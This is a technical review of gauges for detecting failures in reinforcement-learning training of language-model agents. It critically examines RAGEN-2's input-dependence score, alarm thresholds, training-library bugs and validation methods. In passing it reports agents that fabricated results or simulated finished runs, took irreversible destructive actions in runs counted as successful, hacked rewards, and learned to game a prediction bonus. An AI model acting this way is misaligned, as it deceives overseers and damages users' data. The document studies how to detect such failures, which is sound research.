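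Two models judged the successful runs for irreversible destructive actions. One flagged 3 runs and the other flagged 14. The study's counts imply about 1,150 successful runs, so the rate was 0.3% by one judge and 1.2% by the other. Both rates are low, but the nearly fivefold difference makes the measurement uncertain. The audit also found agents that fabricated results or simulated a finished run, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check.

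Existing models are unreliable at auditing agents' runs. The best of six found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. On the simpler task of detecting whether a software run had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures but was wrong about two in five of the runs it flagged, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to audit runs. Using it to choose among several attempts raised success on one terminal benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%. This shows that Scout can pick out attempts that pass the benchmark's check, but it is little evidence of whether Scout would detect harm in them.

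The study does not compare agents before and after training, so it can't show that reinforcement learning makes such harm more frequent. But an outcome-based reward doesn't discourage the harm if the final check doesn't depend on the destroyed data.

### Faults in the training system

Some failures start in the software that computes the updates. Rollouts often come from a slightly different version of the model than the one being updated. The *importance ratio*, a token's probability under one version divided by its probability under the other, corrects for this. Bajaj describes an error in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. With one setting of its GRPO code, TRL corrected the KL penalty using the average ratio of a whole response instead of each token's own ratio.

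Suppose four tokens have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Their average is 1, so the faulty code gives the first two tokens twice their correct weight and the last token half its correct weight. The average looks normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3.

Bajaj documents the bug but supports the claims about its effects mostly by argument. The case study states that loss, reward and benchmark scores looked healthy in affected runs, but it doesn't compare runs with and without the fix, so it measures neither the damage nor how normal the curves looked. The effect must also depend on the weight of the KL penalty. The same error would have changed nothing in a run without that penalty, such as the coding run of Raoof and colleagues.

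Bajaj calls this blindness structural, meaning that no available measurement would have revealed the fault. That seems too strong, because the paper lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to find the fault. A developer could compute the correction for one fixed batch with an independent implementation and compare the results. The blindness was therefore incidental by the paper's own definitions. The paper's other training cases describe known problems again, including test questions leaking into the training data. Its 50 incidents concern deployed systems, and 14 of the incidents are composites rather than single real events.

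A related fault can arise when one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, because the two may calculate slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Raoof and colleagues used this common division and allowed rollouts to be up to 16 steps old. If every token's log-probability differs by 0.001 in the same direction, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities is 1.001 for one token, but e², or about 7.4, for a response of 2,000 tokens. A developer can check for this fault by scoring the same text with the same weights in both programs, where every ratio should be very close to 1. Bajaj's cases do not include this fault, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it degrades an agent.

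Crashes can distort training too. Of the 746 failed runs that Desai and colleagues examined, 141 had crashed before the agent did anything. If a training system records one such crash as a failure in a group of eight attempts, and the other seven succeed, the group appears to have mixed outcomes and GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.38 instead of zero. The crash would also raise reward variance, making training look healthier. To avoid this kind of error, Raoof and colleagues excluded temporary infrastructure failures from their updates. Logging the number of excluded attempts would show when these failures were becoming more common.

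### Matching failures to gauges

In the table, "likely", "sometimes" and "unlikely" describe how likely a gauge is to detect the failure, based on published experiments. A blank means no evidence was found, even where there is a good argument that the gauge would miss the failure.

| Failure | Entropy | Cross-scoring | Reward variance | Task replacement | Other gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template collapse | Unlikely | Likely | Sometimes | | |
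| Repetitive reasoning in the Echo Trap | Sometimes | | Sometimes | | |
| Actions that ignore the task | | | | Likely | Attention to the task description: sometimes |
| Reasoning that does not affect the action | | | | | Swapped or altered reasoning: likely |
| Reward hacking | | | | | Hidden outcome checks and audits of runs: likely, if the exploit leaves a trace |
| Narrowed ability | Unlikely | | | | Pass@k: likely |
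| Harm in successful runs | | | | | Audit of the whole run: sometimes; pattern search: unlikely |
| Overlong or repetitive runs | | | | | Timeout rate and repeated tool calls: likely |
| Wrong importance ratio | | | | | Comparison with a specification: likely, from one case |
| Mismatch between sampling and training programs | | | | | |

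## How well the measures have been validated

The "likely" rating for cross-scoring against template collapse rests almost entirely on *RAGEN-2*. *RAGEN-2* describes a falling input-dependence score as an early warning of degraded reasoning. A developer can act on that warning only if the score falls before the success rate does, runs with lower scores are less successful, and a threshold found in one setting works in another. The threshold has to transfer because someone starting a new run has no failed copies of it from which to set the threshold.

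No preprint seems to have independently replicated *RAGEN-2* since it came out in April 2026, so all three premises still depend on its own experiments.

### Does the score fall before success?

The evidence that retrieval accuracy falls before success comes from one set of training curves. Wang and colleagues plot success, retrieval accuracy and entropy for an unfiltered run and for runs with entropy regularisation, KL regularisation or filtering by reward variance. They report that retrieval accuracy fell well before success in the unfiltered run and stayed high in the others. Five other versions of the retrieval score followed the same pattern, but all are computed from the same matrix of log-likelihoods, so their agreement adds little evidence.

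Wang and colleagues don't identify the environment or the number of seeds behind each curve in the captions or discussion. They also don't report a false-alarm rate or a lead time in steps. Even if none of the three healthy curves would have set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), assuming each curve is a single run.

The paper describes the decline as invisible to entropy-based monitoring, but its caption describes entropy in the unfiltered run as spiking. A developer watching for sudden rises in entropy might have noticed the problem just as early.

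They also say the pattern appeared in all of their training configurations, but their comparison of 40 combinations of model, algorithm and task gives only success rates. Every table that includes a dependence score reports results from a single model with 3 billion parameters on Sokoban.

Research on a different failure provides the kind of timing data missing here. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It defines lead time as the step at which misalignment first reaches 6% minus the step at which the alarm predicts that it has. In 24 runs where both happened, the alarm was early in 4, simultaneous in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead time was zero. The alarm went off falsely at only 2.0% of checkpoints with misalignment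 below 6%. It was good at detecting the failure but seldom gave advance notice, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

Simpler signals may give earlier warning. In a search agent in *What Broke & Why*, the number of turns per attempt spiked about 15 steps before reward fell, and the guide suggests treating 1.5 times the baseline number as a warning. Counting turns takes almost no computation, so a dependence score that needs extra passes through the model should either warn earlier or detect failures that leave the turn count unchanged. *RAGEN-2* does not compare dependence scores with turn counts.

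A signal can also give less warning when a run is close to stable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies training on rollouts from older copies of the model and finds that gradient alignment rises late in runs that collapse. At a learning rate near the boundary between stable and unstable training, alignment stayed close to its level in stable runs, then rose sharply around the collapse. Testing a signal only on severe failures could therefore exaggerate how much warning it gives.

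### Does the score predict success?

Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between success and each measure across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings. It is +1 if the runs fall in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite. The best dependence score, a z-score over whole trajectories, had a correlation of +0.39 with success. The correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14.

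The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. The dependence score accounts for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in how the runs rank by success, and entropy accounts for 1–2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the score predicts performance "twice as reliably as entropy does". The factor of two doesn't match their results, in which the score's correlation with performance is about 3 times as large as entropy's and the share of variation it accounts for is 8 to 13 times as large. The word "reliably" is a more serious problem, because the score leaves most of the variation unexplained. In their conference abstract, they write that the score correlates with final performance "far more strongly than entropy", which is true of their figures, but they don't mention how weak the stronger correlation is.

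Their further claim that entropy's correlation has the wrong sign is doubtful, because a correlation of −0.14 is as informative as one of +0.14, and a slightly negative value would be expected if entropy tends to fall as agents improve.

The correlation of +0.39 is the best among several scores, so some of it may be luck. *RAGEN-2* does not give the number of runs. If there were 20 independent runs and no real relationship, a single score would reach +0.39 or more about 4% of the time, while the best of six independent scores would do so about 24% of the time. The paper's six types of score overlap heavily, so the true figure for 20 runs would lie between these two. The best-scoring variant also divides by a standard deviation unrelated to input dependence, which could have contributed to its correlation.

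The runs are also not independent, because those in one sweep share most of their settings. Suppose half of a large set of runs use a filter that raises both success and the score so much that every filtered run ranks above every unfiltered one on both. Even if the score were unrelated to success within each half, the correlation over all the runs would be 0.75. A developer who has already decided whether to use the filter would learn nothing about success from the score.

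It is also unclear when the two quantities were measured. One passage refers to final performance, and another to the success rate with no time given. Testing whether the score predicts success would require comparing an earlier score with later success, for example the score at step 100 with success at step 400.

### Runs that do not fit

*RAGEN-2* reports retrieval accuracy for individual runs in its ablations, so readers can check the relationship directly. All the runs trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban. "Top-p" keeps the smallest set of tasks that accounts for a given share of the batch's reward variance, "top-k" keeps a fixed share of the tasks, and "min-p" keeps tasks whose variance exceeds a given fraction of the highest variance. A run counts as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

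| Tasks used for the update | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 38% | 84% | No |
| Top-p, 0.5 | 29% | 83% | No |
| Top-k, 0.25 | 22% | 86% | No |
| Top-k, 0.5 | 44% | 89% | No |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 42% | 67% | No |
| Min-p, 0.2 | 45% | 36% | No |
| Chosen by total reward | 24% | 80% | Yes |
| Chosen by entropy | 20% | 41% | Yes |
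| Chosen by variance of entropy | 23% | 70% | Yes |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | Yes |
| Lowest reward variance | 29% | 47% | No |

The most successful run, with min-p at 0.2, had the lowest retrieval accuracy. The run that chose tasks by response length had the highest accuracy and the lowest success, and it collapsed. Its accuracy may have been high because its traces copied out much of the puzzle.

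The first seven rows form one block of the published table. If d is the difference between a run's rank on success and its rank on retrieval accuracy, the rank correlation for n runs is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

For these seven runs, the squared differences add up to 60, so the correlation is 1 − 360/336, or −0.07. A second block contains the unfiltered run, the run with top-p at 0.9 and the four runs that chose tasks by another measure. Its squared differences add up to 32, which gives a correlation of +0.09. Entropy does about equally well, with +0.13 in the first block and +0.09 in the second. Over all 12 runs, the correlation between retrieval accuracy and success is −0.16.

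One run in each block accounts for much of this. Removing the min-p run at 0.2 raises the first correlation to +0.49, and removing the length-filter run raises the second to +0.9. With seven runs, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results cannot rule out a true value of +0.39. The correlations also compare each run's highest success rate with its retrieval accuracy at that step, so they cannot show whether accuracy fell before a collapse.

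Repeating the runs could also change how the settings rank. The top-p 0.9 setting has a peak success of 38% in this table, but what appears to be the same setting reached 28.9% in one other comparison and 23.6% in two more. That spread of about 14 points is as large as many of the differences between settings.

Wang and colleagues also compared filtering tasks with filtering rollouts. Filtering rollouts kept all eight tasks but used only the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% without filtering to 16.8%, while the dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The gain is about 20 more puzzles solved out of the 512 in the test, which could be chance. But if a falling score predicted lower success, success should not have risen at all when the score fell by three-quarters.

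The scale of these scores is unclear because the run that filtered by task scored 1.80, which is too high for a retrieval accuracy. The text also describes keeping the top 8 and bottom 8 rollouts of each task, which would be all 16, but the table lists 64 rollouts per update, which implies 8 per task.

The best defence of the score is that Wang and colleagues designed it to track the quality of reasoning, not success alone. An agent can play badly despite reasoning about each puzzle, as the agent in the run with the length filter may have done, or play well while writing generic text. In *RAGEN*'s Sokoban experiments, an agent that skipped the reasoning solved almost as many puzzles as one that reasoned. If reasoning contributes so little to success, even a perfect measure of its quality would correlate weakly with success.

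This defence is reasonable, but it removes the main evidence for the score, because Wang and colleagues validate the score by its correlation with success. If success is the wrong standard, the score should be tested against another, such as people's judgements, made without knowing the score, of which traces fit their puzzles. *RAGEN-2* reports no such comparison.

### Does a threshold carry over?

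Wang and colleagues do not propose an alarm threshold for the dependence score, so there has been none to test elsewhere. Their software uses other measures to decide when to stop a run, stopping it if reward variance collapses or if success stays below 1% for five evaluations in a row.

In the 12 Sokoban runs, an alarm for retrieval accuracy below 60% would have flagged two of the five runs that collapsed and two of the seven that did not, including the most successful run. Other thresholds would not help much, because the stable run has the higher accuracy in 19 of the 35 possible pairs of a stable and a collapsed run, or 54%, where chance would be 50%. These accuracies come from each run's best step, so an alarm that tracked accuracy throughout training might do better.

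The right threshold would also depend on how many inputs the batch contains and how similar they are.

Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran a proper test of a frozen alarm for another failure. The preprint, by a single independent researcher, covers 74 training runs. In some of them, agents received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In ALFWorld, several of these agents learned to stay in predictable situations and stopped completing tasks. The alarm goes off when three conditions hold together:

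- entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy is at least 95%;
- attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length.

Yu Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied them unchanged to three others, where the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse. It also went off in one of 11 runs that looked healthy during training, but this may not have been a false alarm, because the run scored below its baseline in a later evaluation. With so few runs, the three detections are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in 11 is compatible with a true false alarm rate as high as 41%.

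The combination of conditions matters because low entropy alone would have misled a developer. In a run that used a different training method, entropy dropped to 0.04 before success climbed from 28% to 59% in a few steps. But the alarm would have missed the collapse of a larger model trained with that other method, because its third condition is that attempts run to full length, and this model's did not.

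Reliable warnings also seem hard to produce from ordinary training logs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasting methods the first 20% of each run, along with its settings and code where available. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance. The forecasts relied on loss and reward curves. Measures of input dependence might do better, but the study did not test them.

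A measure also needs a low false-alarm rate to be useful when most runs are healthy. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs fail, and that a measure flags half of the failing runs but also one in five healthy runs. It would flag 5 failing runs and 18 healthy ones, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct.

### What better validation would involve

A convincing test would start with a known amount of degradation. For example, a researcher could train copies of a healthy agent so that 10%, 25% or 50% of their traces come from a stock of generic paragraphs. If healthy traces always match their own input and stock paragraphs match at random, retrieval accuracy with 8 inputs should be 91%, 78% and 56%. The copies would write the generic text themselves, so each trace would still be scored by the model that produced it.

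The test should also include losses that are harder to detect. For example, every trace in another set of copies could remain specific to the type of puzzle but omit the details of the map. Retrieval accuracy with 8 inputs might hardly change. Knowing the smallest loss that the score can detect would be more useful to a developer than knowing how the score correlates with success.

Negative controls, runs in which the gauge should not raise an alarm, are just as important. Examples include successful runs whose traces become shorter or whose entropy falls. The controls should also include tasks where the same reasoning is appropriate across inputs, since these can make a healthy agent look collapsed.

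Random rewards provide another control. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained language models on arithmetic problems with rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct. In one experiment, a model's accuracy rose by only 4.5 percentage points on average over 16 runs, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. Results from one or two runs per condition could therefore be very misleading. These were single-turn problems, and the spread across runs may differ for agents.

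Rewarding agents by the toss of a fair coin would be a demanding test of reward variance as a measure of training signal. The expected variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a reward of 0 or 1, so reward variance would indicate plenty of signal when there was none. The same control would test the signal-to-noise explanation of template collapse, which predicts that the agents' reasoning would come to depend less on the input.

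A researcher should choose the alarm rule on one set of runs and apply it unchanged to runs with other seeds, environments and batch sizes. Registering predictions in advance makes it clear when they fail. Yu Wang registered a prediction that weaker models would collapse earlier and the largest would collapse last. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did reach zero success first, at step 30, but the 8-billion-parameter model reached it at step 65, before the 4-billion-parameter model at step 85.

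The number of runs needed depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one healthy run in ten triggers an alarm, a researcher needs 29 healthy runs without an alarm. To show with the same confidence that the measure detects at least 80% of failures, a researcher needs 14 failed runs, all of them detected. For small models in Sokoban, this takes a lot of compute but is feasible.

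False alarms should be counted per run. If an alarm has an independent 1% chance of going off by mistake at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm over 400 steps is 98%. Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces false alarms but delays the alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this on alarms that monitor a model's responses token by token. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row allowed a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the first alarm came no earlier.

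Lead time is useful only if the developer can still act on the warning. In Yu Wang's main run with the 4-billion-parameter model, success began to decline steadily around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Phasing out the prediction reward early prevented collapse, but phasing it out over the whole run did not, and no change to the training rescued a model that had already collapsed. An alarm at step 60 would come 25 steps before success reached zero, but too late to phase out the reward early. The developer could still go back to an earlier copy of the model, so a study should report lead time separately for each possible response.

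Researchers should also compare any new measure with a forecast from the success curve alone, because a dependence score that falls at the same time as success adds little information to that curve. On the reward curves collected by Zhao and colleagues, the best language model's forecast had 43% less error than repeating the last value, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had 13% less.

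Finally, the tests need to be validated on larger models. *RAGEN-2* reports success for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but its tables give dependence scores only for the 3-billion-parameter model. Model size can affect whether training collapses. The other training method in Yu Wang's experiments, which taught the agent to predict its next observation without rewarding it for doing so, caused no collapse in ten ALFWorld runs with the 4-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs at full strength ended with zero success.

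### When a gauge becomes a training target

Even if low input dependence is a sign of trouble, rewarding high input dependence may not fix the problem. Yu Wang's experiments show how this kind of remedy can fail. In them, agents received an extra reward for prediction accuracy, which is a plausible sign that an agent understands its environment. This reward could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

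The trouble began in groups where every attempt failed, because rewards then differed only in small terms such as the prediction reward. If four failed attempts earn prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, GRPO's rescaling turns these into advantages of −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Prediction rewards a tenth as large would give the same advantages. The update therefore pushed the agent towards predictable situations as strongly as it would normally push it towards success. As the agent failed more often, more groups consisted entirely of failures, and the effect grew.

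By the end, the collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. When Yu Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% of a standard run with no prediction reward. The failure therefore came from the combination of the prediction reward and the way GRPO scaled it.

A reward for retrieval accuracy would probably face the same problem. An agent could easily earn it by copying the map or adding one word that identifies the puzzle, without planning any better. Retrieval accuracy would then no longer measure the quality of the reasoning.

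Training on a measure can still be useful if other measures confirm the improvement. Liu and colleagues penalised a falling cost ratio between tasks, then checked source-action persistence and success on held-out tasks, and both improved. Success on held-out tasks is the stronger check because persistence, like the penalty, is calculated by replacing the task description.

When training on a measure improves an agent's performance, the gain may not come from the property being measured. When Yu Wang trained agents to predict the next observation without rewarding them for it, average success over three runs rose from about 47% to 61%. Training on shuffled observations or random words instead gave an average of 66% over six runs, so the content of the predictions cannot explain the gain. A method that trains on a measure of input dependence needs a similar control, with the same number of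 extra updates but no useful information about the task.

Developers can also end up optimizing for a measure that isn't in the reward, if they use it to choose settings or checkpoints. Choosing the best of the 12 Sokoban runs by retrieval accuracy would have selected the one with the length filter, which had the lowest success and later collapsed. One precaution is to keep at least one measure out of these decisions and use it only to check the final agent.
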